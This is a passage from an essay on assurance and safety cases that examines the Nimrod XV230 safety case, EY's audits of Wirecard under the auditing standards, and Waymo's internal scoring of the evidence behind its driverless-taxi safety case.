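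They think the final probability could help decide how much evidence a less critical system needs. The aircraft software guidelines DO-178C already require less evidence for less critical software. Developers must write both high-level and detailed requirements at levels A to C, but only high-level requirements at level D, the least critical of the four. Without the detailed requirements, it is harder to justify the claim that the program does what it is supposed to do, but the guidelines allow this where a failure would do less harm.

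Assurance 2.0 depends on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby had mainly flight controls, nuclear plants and similar systems in mind. Developers of AI systems often lack that understanding. They can still separate measured claims, such as a test score, from useful ones, such as safe behaviour, but the theory connecting the two will usually be the weakest part of their case.

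## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), and its safety case was complete by 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the aircraft had just refuelled in flight from a tanker. Eleven minutes later, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar, but the last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning.

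The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes of the accident. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. He called the actual safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

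The fuel most likely overflowed from a valve during the refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and reached the cross-feed duct in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. The duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could restart engines in flight, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). The valve and the duct both worked as designed, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain set up after the accident. The fault was in the design, and it grew over 20 years. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling system that drew on it in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989.

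### Who wrote, checked and accepted the case

BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) was the customer. It accepted BAE's work and then decided what to do about the remaining hazards. The whole case cost about £400,000.

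When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" (a hazard could be both). For many of them, it had only vaguely recommended further work. According to the Review's summary, BAE nevertheless gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, added that the customer signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

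The reports marked open hazards with the word "Open", so any reader could have counted them. But the project team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The word served the same purpose as the diamond that marks an undeveloped goal in GSN, but it didn't help because nobody looked for it.

Each organisation seems to have relied on work that another had not done. The project team behaved as though BAE had assessed the hazards and QinetiQ had checked the assessment. QinetiQ trusted BAE's account of its own work. BAE knew that the work was incomplete, but left the rest for others to do later. All three approved the case, BAE as its author, QinetiQ as independent adviser and the project team as customer. These approvals all depended on BAE's work, but a later reader might have taken them for three separate judgements. QinetiQ would apparently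 have signed whether the reports were good or bad, so its signature was no evidence that they were good.

The project team was also under pressure. In the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave writes that the MOD's logistics organisation had a target to cut its costs by 20% in five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for Nimrods. He thought this partly explained the neglect of the safety case but did not excuse it.

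In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures, and apologised for them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, the company also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, but the RAF's Board of Inquiry had photographs and recording equipment from the crash site, and British and American investigators confirmed its main conclusions.

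### The hazard that proved fatal

The safety case listed the risk of a fire around the duct as hazard H73. BAE left the hazard open and unclassified. The project team then rated it "Tolerable" without a realistic assessment to justify that rating. FlightGlobal reported that the Board of Inquiry also thought the danger in this bay had received an "overly optimistic" category.

The case did give reasons for thinking that the bay was safe. The Military Aviation Authority lists several that were false:

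| According to the safety case | In fact | What would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| A system in the bay would detect and put out a fire. | The bay had no such system. | The aircraft's drawings, or a look inside the bay |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply air conditioning. | A conversation with a crew |
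| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others. | An inspection of a few aircraft |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. | The maintenance records |

None of these checks needed new research. People can check the first three claims just by looking, which Cartwright and Hardie accept as a reason for a premise to stand on its own. But somebody has to inspect the aircraft, and a reviewer in an office can't. A dated photograph of the bay would have been a small piece of evidence, and whoever took it would have seen that the fire suppression system did not exist. That error may have been the most harmful of the four, because a reader who thinks a system will put out any fire has less reason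 to worry about how one could start.

The case did cite evidence for its claim about leaks, but only "in-service data", which was too vague to reveal the mistake. Simple arithmetic would have been enough to raise doubts. At one leak per million flying hours, the fleet would have to fly 26 million hours a year to have a leak every fortnight. The figure may have been for a single coupling, of which each aircraft had many. But even with 500 couplings per aircraft (an invented number), about six Nimrods would have to be in the air around the clock all year. If the case had cited specific records, with their dates and the number of leaks, a maintenance engineer could have spotted the error at once.

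The safety case omitted the most likely source of the fuel. RAF crews had already seen fuel come out of the valve during refuelling, and earlier experience had shown that fuel on the outside of the aircraft could get back in through joints and seals. Records of those incidents could have exposed the omission, but only to a reader who was looking for missing hazards. Checking the evidence for every claim would not have revealed it, because the safety case made no claim about the valve.

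### Thirty years of flying

Haddon-Cave explained that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew. They treated the aircraft's safety as, in Cartwright and Hardie's terms, already well established, but it was the case's top claim, which shouldn't be exempt from needing documented evidence on those grounds.

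BAE, QinetiQ and the project team all shared the assumption, so none of them had a reason to dispute it. A rule that authors need to prove only disputed facts would have allowed the assumption to stand without proof.

The record was less reassuring than it sounded. The fleet had lost aircraft before, including one that the crew ditched because they couldn't put out a fire. For the first 20 years, Nimrods also had no permanent equipment for refuelling in flight, so those years provided little evidence about the danger of refuelling. From the late 1990s, the RAF used the fleet more heavily as its ducts and couplings aged.

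Even if the aircraft had never been modified, its accident-free record would have had to be very long to be strong evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has a 2% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a fire in one particular bay. The probability of no such fire in 30 years is 0.98^30, or about 0.55, compared with 1 if the bay were perfectly safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's measures run from −1 to 1, and the clean record scores (1 − 0.55) / (1 + 0.55), or about 0.29. For the 15 years between the refuelling modification and the handover, the score falls to 0.15, slightly below the score for the sales manager's unsupported claim about the pump alarm.

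In November 2004 the duct of the cooling system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". In 1998 a team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness had also warned of low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between resources and demands. Notes of a meeting that September dismiss its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The MOD thus demanded evidence from people who said that the fleet might become unsafe, but a few years later its project team accepted, on very little evidence, that the fleet was safe. If a reader relaxes the standard for one side, it makes more sense to relax it for the warnings, because investigating a false alarm usually does much less harm than a crash.

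The assumption is easier to judge when someone writes it out in full. "Nimrods have flown for 30 years" needs no documented evidence, but "Nimrods of this age, with this duct, can refuel in flight without a serious risk of fire" does, and the fleet's history did not supply it. Long service can still be good evidence if the design and its use have stayed the same and someone has kept track of the failures. Some standards require too little evidence of this kind. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, criticises the safety standard IEC 61508 for its weak requirements for reusing software on the grounds that it is "proven in use".

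### Shorter cases, written by people who know the aircraft

Many of the MOD's safety cases had similar faults. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them in back offices, and padded them to justify their invoices and give the reports a "thud factor". Auditors tended to check the process of writing a case, not whether its contents were right. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the Nimrod case, and very few knew that it existed. The full case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

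Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but change them in several ways:

- The regulator and the armed services should write them, instead of paying industry to do so.
- The people who fly and maintain the aircraft should have a major role.
- Each type of aircraft should have one concise case for its whole life, with a single register of risks.
- The name should change to "Risk Case", because the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

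He also wanted the cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Better evidence could have prevented the accident, but that evidence was mostly in the maintenance records and on the aircraft, and a longer report would not have helped unless its writers had looked there. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, Lord Cullen had similarly suggested that a safety case need not contain every detail of how the operator assessed each risk, if it names the methods and tells readers where to find the details. This keeps the case short, but it works only if some readers follow the references.

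Bringing the work in-house also has a drawback, because a regulator that owns a case is less independent when judging it. The project team that accepted the Nimrod case was already part of the MOD. The recommendation to involve crews and maintainers seems stronger, since they could have corrected at least two of the false claims in the table from memory.

In December 2009, the MOD said it accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including the new approach to safety cases. However, the new regulator kept the name "safety case", and it later found that safety cases were too often collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claims.

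### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks careless authors are only part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she points out that regulators differ widely in how they decide whether a system is safe enough and in the evidence they require. Her best-known objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. An author whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for signs that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match those of Haddon-Cave, who said that safety cases tend to be self-fulfilling prophecies.

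The reader of a safety case may develop the same bias. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as saying that the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence and stops acting as an adversary. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked in reply why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". Those certifiers also read evidence from a company that wants approval, but they work mostly from lists of objectives. If the bias comes from reading one side's evidence, replacing safety cases with lists of objectives won't remove it.

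In the later discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reports that assessors behave in much the same way under both systems, and that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in both. The writer sees no systematic bias. This is useful experience, but it is one person's impression, and an assessor would find it hard to notice a bias that all the assessors shared. Another message under the same title, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), objects to the term "confirmation bias". Its writer takes Leveson to mean that people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe when they rely on a safety case than when they tick off specific precautions. The writer accepts that this may be true, but says the psychological label doesn't explain why. Testing the comparison would require accident records from similar industries under the two systems, and the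 participants offered none.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases. They reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers write the case only after finishing the system, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. The Nimrod's safety case, however, did come late, more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. By then, concluding that the aircraft was unsafe could have meant an expensive redesign or limits on flying. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, called the result of such pressure an "apologetic safety case", in which the author makes the best of whatever evidence is available.

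Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, and reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias. If that is right, the remedy has to include people other than the author. Kelly wanted a reviewer with the skill to challenge the claims and assumptions, and complained that organisations often overlook that skill. Bloomfield and Rushby's use of defeaters requires the author to challenge the case in a similar way. Either practice might have helped with H73, but only if someone had gone to look at the aircraft.

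The duct had been in the Nimrod since about 1969, and the people responsible for the fleet failed to deal with the danger for more than 30 years without a safety case. The Nimrod's history therefore doesn't show that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. But the safety case did add false reassurance. It wrongly stated that the dry bay had a fire suppression system, so someone who wondered about a fire there could read that instead of having to find out what was in the bay.

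## Wirecard and what financial auditors may accept

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside firm of auditors gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Like QinetiQ with the Nimrod, the auditors get much of their information from the organisation they are judging. But written rules govern how far they may rely on what it tells them, and many countries base these rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its reported cash did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for nearly a decade.

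### A signed statement is necessary but never enough

ISA 580 covers written representations, which are statements that managers sign to confirm certain matters or to support other evidence. Under two national versions, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018) and AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018), auditors must obtain these statements, but the statements are never sufficient evidence on their own for anything they cover.

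Auditors also can't ask for less other evidence just because the managers' statements are reliable. This is stricter than Burr and Leslie's rule, under which a reviewer who trusts the author may do without documents. But auditors who doubt the managers' competence or integrity have to consider how that doubt affects everything the managers have told them and the rest of the evidence.

A signed statement can't replace other evidence, but auditors require one because they can check every document in a file and still not know whether the company has withheld any. Managers have to confirm in the statement that they have provided all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. The signature is weak evidence, because a manager who is hiding a contract will probably sign anyway. However, an honest manager who has forgotten a contract may think harder before signing a statement than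 when answering a question aloud, and may remember it.

Managers' intentions are also hard to check in any other way. The value of an investment in the accounts can depend on whether the company means to keep it, and the auditors may be unable to establish this without a signed statement. They can then test the statement by considering:

- whether the managers have carried out their stated intentions in the past
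- their reasons for the plan
- whether the company is able to carry it out
- whether anything else in the audit contradicts it.

Suppose a company says it will keep a bond for ten years, but it must repay a large loan next spring and can raise the money only by selling the bond. The statement is hard to believe, even if the managers are sincere. A pump manufacturer that promises to recall faulty pumps is also stating an intention, so a reviewer could test the promise in the same four ways.

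Auditors learn much more from a manager's refusal to sign a statement than from a signature, as with the sales manager who avoids a question about the pump's alarm. If managers refuse, the auditors must discuss the refusal with them and reassess the managers' integrity. If managers won't confirm that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, or that they have disclosed everything, the auditors must disclaim an opinion, which means declining to say whether the accounts are fair. They must do the same if they doubt the managers' integrity so much that these statements are unreliable.

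### How the evidence reached the auditor

ISA 500 roughly ranks audit evidence by reliability. Evidence from independent sources outside the company is generally better than evidence from inside it, and inside evidence is better when the company has good controls over its records. What auditors observe directly is better than what they learn indirectly. Documents are better than oral statements, and originals are better than copies.

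These generalisations can conflict. If a finance director forwards a scanned letter from the company's bank, the letter seems to come from an outside source, but it is a copy that the director could have altered.

ISA 505 describes a way to avoid this problem, the external confirmation, in which a third party replies to the auditor in writing. The auditor decides whom to ask, checks the address, sends the request and arranges for the reply to come back without passing through the company. The company may have to give the bank permission to answer. If managers won't let the auditor send the request, the auditor has to ask why, consider whether the refusal suggests fraud, and look for other evidence.

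The ISAs leave auditors some judgement about when to seek a confirmation. In 2022, the international board that writes them proposed a revised ISA 500 with more emphasis on qualities of evidence such as authenticity and bias. It later moved that work into a wider project on audit evidence.

### The money in escrow

Wirecard processed payments between merchants, banks and card companies. It said it passed some of this work to three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which owed it a commission. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* says that, on paper, this partner business brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits. Wirecard's administrator later found that the business probably did not exist.

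A trustee supposedly held the commission in escrow accounts as security in case merchants failed to pay what they owed. Auditors who examined EY's files for the German parliament found this arrangement strange. Their report, Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags*, points out that Wirecard's partners already had four other layers of protection and that no merchant had ever defaulted. Yet the security kept growing, so Wirecard received hardly any cash from the business. Wirecard also earned higher margins on this business than on its own payment business, although it did less of the work.

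The most detailed account of how EY checked the balances is a secondary source, a commercial case study by Unfolding Values. According to this account, EY obtained no independent bank confirmations for the 2016, 2017 and 2018 audits, and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. The money was then supposed to be at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. OCBC later said that it had no such accounts and that EY had not asked it for confirmation in those years.

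Press reports support parts of this account. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that EY failed for several years to request crucial account information from a Singapore bank. Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* cites an anonymous source who said that EY's evidence had come from Wirecard's own statements and not from neutral third parties such as banks.

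EY also let Wirecard count the escrow money as ordinary cash. Under accounting rules, a company should normally report separately any cash pledged as security, because it can't freely spend that cash. The justification for treating Wirecard's money differently involved a bank guarantee. Rödl & Partner found nothing in EY's files for 2015 to show that the guarantee existed or that Wirecard could have obtained one.

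Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said the account documents were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency. According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026), the administrator has still found no trace of the money, which recent German reports put at €1.7 billion. Judges in the criminal trial of three former managers have presented the defendants with forged account balances.

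Weeks before it collapsed, Wirecard published *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), which listed "balance confirmations" from the company's partners and trustees among the documents supporting its revenues. A reader who checked only whether the balances were documented would have been satisfied.

### How EY cleared the 2016 accounts

According to the parliamentary investigators, a whistleblower made allegations in 2016 about Wirecard's purchase of three Indian companies, including that one of them, Hermes, had recorded sham revenue. EY's forensic specialists began to investigate. On 16 March 2017, EY told Wirecard that it lacked proper evidence for some revenues from 2015 and 2016 and might have to qualify its opinion, according to a court judgment published by the legal database Omnilex (2025). EY repeated the threat on 29 March but gave an unqualified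 opinion on 5 April.

Rödl & Partner (2021) looked in the files for the evidence that had changed EY's mind:

| What EY needed to know | What it accepted |
|---|---|
| Had Hermes recorded sham revenue? | Mainly explanations from Wirecard's board, although the forensic team had found signs that someone had inflated profits |
| Did senior managers own part of the fund that sold the companies? | Denials from the board, with signed representations from the board and the managers below it |
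| Had Hermes's finance chief tried to bribe an auditor? | The board's impression that the two had a personal dispute |
| Would debtors pay about €55 million that they owed Wirecard? | Some part-payments, but mostly memos and emails from Wirecard executives |

The second row contains a written representation of the kind ISA 580 covers. EY used it to settle a question about the people who signed it, while the forensic team's work on that question was still pending. The team had not yet interviewed anyone or searched any emails. The board had the investigation stopped in 2018.

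Some of the memos about the debts had been in use since 2014. EY could file them as documents, but a memo by an executive only puts the executive's claim in writing. Reusing a memo each year added no new information about whether the debtor could pay.

When EY's team planned the audit, it ranked evidence from inside the company, including management's statements, below evidence from outside, and noted that such statements needed further support. The investigators concluded that EY nevertheless relied mainly on the word of people who might be under suspicion. The investigators judged the audits by German standards rather than the ISAs, but both require auditors to find other evidence to support managers' statements.

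One of the better-looking documents was a confirmation from a debtor, Centurion, that it owed Wirecard money. It arrived on 4 April, the day before EY gave its opinion. The person who signed it also held a position at PayEasy, one of Wirecard's three partner companies. A confirmation in the right form is much less useful if its signer isn't independent.

The investigators' evidence had a similar weakness. They spent a month reading files on sealed laptops in EY's Berlin office, and it wasn't their job to check whether the files were complete. They worked on the principle "Not documented, not done", so they could have missed checks that EY made but didn't record. However, the files counted against EY, which had no reason to invent records that would embarrass it. Documents from a party under investigation are stronger evidence when they harm its case.

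### What one letter could have shown

If OCBC's statement is right, EY would have learned that there were no such accounts by writing to the bank. The bank might have needed the trustee's permission to reply, but if the trustee had refused, EY would have had a reason to investigate further. The Irish Times reports that Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the criminal trial, has said in court that EY could have acted differently and that the whole matter would then have come out more than a year earlier.

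Some invented figures show how much it matters whether the evidence comes from the company or directly from the bank. Suppose that 2% of balances like Wirecard's are fictitious. A company can produce a bank document with probability 0.99 if the balance is real and 0.95 if it is fictitious, because a company that invents a balance will probably forge the documents too. If the auditor asks the bank directly, the bank confirms a real balance with probability 0.95, since some letters are lost or unanswered, and a fictitious one with probability 0.02.

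| What the auditor has | Chance that the balance is fictitious | Expected amount missing from €1.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 2% | €38 million |
| A bank document supplied by the company | 1.9% | €36 million |
| A confirmation direct from the bank | 0.04% | €0.8 million |
| A request to the bank, but no confirmation | 29% | €543 million |

The company's document hardly changes the chance of fraud. When the bank doesn't answer the auditors' letter, the chance is 29% (last row), so auditors shouldn't ignore the missing reply, even though the balance is still more likely to be real than not. If the bank replied that it had no record of the account, the chance of fraud would be far higher.

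A direct confirmation can still fail if someone at the bank is part of the fraud, or if the company gives the auditor a false address for the bank and answers the letter itself. The auditor therefore needs to find the address independently, and the 0.02 in the example would be too low for an auditor who didn't.

### Sanctions and court rulings

Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), found breaches of professional duty in the Wirecard audits of 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. Another seven had given up their licences, which ended the cases against them. The regulator could not legally name the firm, but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that Wirecard's annual report lists EY as its auditor for the period.

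People with direct knowledge of the investigation told reporters that the regulator considered the audits at least negligent, and in some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent. EY dropped its appeal in March 2024, saying it did not agree with all the findings but wanted to end the proceedings. It has also said that it "deeply regrets" not finding the fraud sooner, which it describes as sophisticated and global. The fraud's sophistication may explain why the documents looked convincing, but it is a weaker excuse for EY not writing to the bank.

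In December 2025, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ordered EY to give Wirecard's insolvency administrator information and access to its files, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. In a ruling reported in October 2026, the court decided that shareholders can't include their claims against EY in a single model case about false information given to investors, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). The lower court had reasoned that Wirecard's management, not EY, published the accounts.

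Shareholders can still sue EY separately for failing in its duties as an auditor. Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a statement by lawyers for the lead claimant, reports that the court also indicated EY would be liable only if it had caused harm intentionally and in breach of good morals. The lawyers believe they can prove this, but if EY was only careless in its checking, investors who relied on its opinion may not be entitled to compensation.

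The criminal court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026). Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, denies involvement and says he firmly believed that the missing money existed. The judges have made clear that they don't believe him. But even if he did believe this, his assurances to EY about the money were false, so EY needed the bank's answer whether or not he was honest.

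### Provenance and the limits of the comparison

An artefact that the party under review has handled may be no better evidence than that party's claim. Its provenance (who made it, who has held it and how it reached the reader) therefore matters as well as its existence. If a pump manufacturer emails a laboratory's test report to a regulator, the regulator knows only that the manufacturer has sent a file that looks like a test report. If the laboratory sends the report directly, the manufacturer has no chance to change the figures. The manufacturer could still have chosen the best pumps for the test, or paid for five tests and mentioned only one, so the regulator should also ask who chose the pumps and whether there were other tests.

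How much provenance matters depends on whether the reader is worried about mistakes or forgery. The maintenance records that could have corrected the Nimrod's safety case came from inside the organisation responsible for the aircraft, but they would still have been useful because the main problem was carelessness and nobody had falsified the records of leaks. A company's own records can expose an honest mistake, but they are poor protection against someone prepared to forge them. Detailed records are harder to forge than a summary, though, because the details have to agree with each other and with records that other people hold.

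The comparison between auditing and engineering fails in an important respect, because no outside body already has a record of how accurately a new pump delivers fluid. A bank keeps its own record of what it owes a customer, and it has reasons to keep that record accurate whatever the customer tells an auditor. The regulator has nobody to write to about the pump, so someone has to test it. The closest equivalent to a bank confirmation would be for the regulator to pick pumps from the warehouse and have an independent laboratory send it the results. This costs much more than a letter and measures only a few pumps on a bench, whereas the bank's reply is about the actual balance in the accounts.

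Outsiders can confirm some claims in an assurance case. A reviewer of the hospital triage tool could write to the members of the expert panel, using addresses from their universities' websites, and ask whether they met and what they concluded. A calibration laboratory can confirm that it issued a certificate, and hospitals can report how often an older model of a pump failed. These checks take little more effort than writing to a bank, but they can't supply a measurement that nobody has made, such as the triage tool's accuracy for patients from poor districts.

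## Waymo's internal scoring of its safety case

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In its safety case, Waymo argues that this service poses no unreasonable risk, and in June 2025 its researchers published a way to score how well the evidence supports that case. The scores are mainly for Waymo's own use. An internal assessor has much better access to the evidence than an auditor like EY had at Wirecard, but works for the company that produced it.

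The scoring belongs to a larger scheme called the Case Credibility Assessment, which Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, introduced two years earlier. The scheme has three parts:

- **The argument.** Is each pass mark for the cars reasonable, and do the pass marks together support the top claim?
- **The evidence.** Did the engineers test rigorously, and did they cover enough situations?
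- **Implementation.** Does the company do what the case describes, and does it update the case?

In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025) added scoring tables for the claims and the evidence. They describe their method as a starting point for the full assessment, and say it isn't conclusive on its own.

### A claim about avoiding collisions

Favarò and colleagues use Waymo's collision avoidance tests as their example. These tests put the driving software in situations where another road user creates the danger, and compare its performance with that of NIEON, a computer model of a human driver. To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model across predefined groups of situations and road users.

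Waymo writes the same kind of claim for each of its test methods. Simplified, the one for collision avoidance is:

The comparison with NIEON gives an explicit criterion for judging how the cars will perform without a driver. The criterion is reasonable, and the tests provide credible evidence that the software meets it.

Test results can support only the second subclaim. Someone could accept that the software matched the model every time and still think a driverless car should do much better than a human. The first subclaim needs a reason for choosing this model and this pass mark.

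Favarò and colleagues then break each subclaim down in a table, in ordinary language. Each row has a step of the argument, a link to internal evidence, limitations and counterarguments. They added the last two columns because of Leveson's criticism that diagrams such as GSN encourage confirmation bias, and they concede that this criticism may apply to their own format too. The collision tests have substantial limitations. They leave out cars with a fault and dangers that the Waymo car itself creates, and they are less informative about the most severe crashes. Whoever fills in the counterargument column has to name the alternatives and explain why Waymo rejected them.

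### Two ratings for a claim and one for its evidence

Schnelle and colleagues rate the support for each claim in two ways. Procedural support is about whether the company has specified a process, and implementation support is about whether it can show that people applied that process. They rate the status of each piece of evidence separately.

Take an invented claim that might appear lower down in the argument about collision tests:

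> Before each software release, engineers add new kinds of danger seen on the road to the tests.

The ratings in this table are also invented, and simpler than a real scale would be.

| What the assessor finds | Procedural support | Implementation support | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written procedure, and records from the last five releases | Good | Good | Keep both up to date |
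| A written procedure, but no records | Good | Poor | Find the records, or start following the procedure |
| Records from five releases, but no procedure | Poor | Good | Write down what the engineers do |
| Only an engineer's word | Poor | Poor | Write the procedure and keep records |

A single score for the claim might not distinguish the two middle rows. A missing record could mean that nobody updated the tests, while a missing procedure may cause no trouble until an experienced engineer leaves.

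A separate rating for the evidence is useful because the written procedure might be an unapproved draft or might apply to an older car. If several claims cite the procedure, the company learns from one poor rating that all of them may have a problem. Even a complete, signed document can give a claim poor support, as when a report on driving on dry roads is cited for a claim about driving in snow.

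Schnelle and colleagues say they built on auditing practice, and their two ratings for claims resemble a common auditing approach, in which an auditor first asks whether a company has an adequate rule and then looks for proof that staff followed it. Schnelle and colleagues ask whether the evidence makes a safety case credible, which goes further than asking whether a company follows its rules.

The two ratings can't fully answer that question because both are about processes. Waymo's engineers could add new dangers before every release, keep perfect records and still choose the easy ones. The claim would then score well even though the tests missed the dangers that matter. In the wider assessment, Favarò and colleagues want assessors to examine the technical rigour of the tests and whether they represent the conditions in which the cars will drive. These judgements are harder to make from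 a file of procedures, and an assessor who leaves them out repeats the mistake of the auditors who checked how the Ministry of Defence wrote its safety cases but not their contents.

### What a low score leads to

The method scores the support for each claim and for the claims in aggregate. The aggregate score can show whether the case is improving, but it can be high even when a few claims have no support.

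Schnelle and colleagues say the results are mainly for internal decisions about continual improvement. This suits the method, because a low score for implementation gives a team specific work to do. Internal use may also help assessors score honestly, since they would be under pressure to be generous if a regulator approved new cities on the basis of Waymo's own scores. The risk is that nobody acts on a score that has no consequences. For example, BAE marked many of the Nimrod's hazards "Open", and its customer accepted the case anyway.

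Missing a safety target has firmer consequences at Waymo. Favarò and colleagues say that it delays approval of a deployment and that engineers must immediately assess how urgent the problem is. Waymo uses twelve acceptance criteria to decide whether the software is ready for the road (Waymo, 2025). A claim's score doesn't show whether the software met a target, since the software might pass a test whose records are missing or fail one with perfect records. Favarò and colleagues similarly say that a driving system isn't necessarily good because the argument for it is well made, or bad because the argument is poorly made.

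Timing affects the scores too. Waymo reviews the cars' readiness before a deployment and monitors them afterwards, and a claim that was well supported for one city or software version may not be for the next. Its test methods are also at different stages of maturity, so some of the arguments based on them are more detailed than others. A new method may score low simply because the team hasn't finished writing the procedures.

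### Claims that rest on judgement

Burr and Leslie would let a trusting reader accept a claim without documents, and colleagues are the most likely to be trusting. Waymo's written standard is stricter, as Favarò et al. say a safety case should support each claim with compelling evidence and explain why the company rejected the alternatives.

Waymo's scoring leaves room for expert judgement about whether the software has met a criterion, for example when data are limited or the road presents too many possible situations to test. Judgement also seems unavoidable for the subclaim that a criterion is reasonable, because no experiment can establish how safe a taxi ought to be. But the experts can record what they decided, what they knew at the time and which other criteria they considered. This doesn't turn the judgement into a measurement, but the record is an artefact that a later reader can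 disagree with.

Internal readers need documents too. Favarò and colleagues chose plain tables over diagrams partly for the "survivability" of the arguments. The engineer who can explain a test today may have left in three years, and the colleagues who inherit the case will then depend on the documents much as an outsider would.

### Insiders as judges

The main doubt about the method is that Waymo's own people are judging Waymo's evidence. Favarò and colleagues describe how the company divides the work of writing and reviewing the safety case:

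1. A team led by certified safety experts writes the case. Its members did not develop or use the test methods that they describe.
2. Experts inside the company, including the owners of each method, check that the description is accurate.
3. Another internal reviewer, independent of both groups, looks for bias.

This arrangement is sensible and probably good at catching errors. Someone who didn't invent the collision tests is more likely to ask why they leave out dangers that the Waymo car creates. But the arrangement does more for competence than for honesty, because all three groups work for a company that wants to expand, and a reviewer who thinks the evidence is too weak may have to tell a manager that a launch should wait.

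Waymo could test for this bias with fairly little work by having an outsider rescore a random selection of claims without seeing the internal scores. If the outsider's scores were consistently lower, that would suggest Waymo's assessors are too lenient. Scoring could also become a paperwork exercise, because a team can raise its score by writing a procedure that doesn't make the car any safer. Hawkins (2025) lists both paperwork exercises and confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current safety cases.

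Favarò and colleagues describe publication as another protection, because it lets other researchers criticise the method. However, they published the method and not the safety case, so an outsider can object to comparing the software with NIEON but can't check whether the linked test report supports the claim.

### What TÜV SÜD audited

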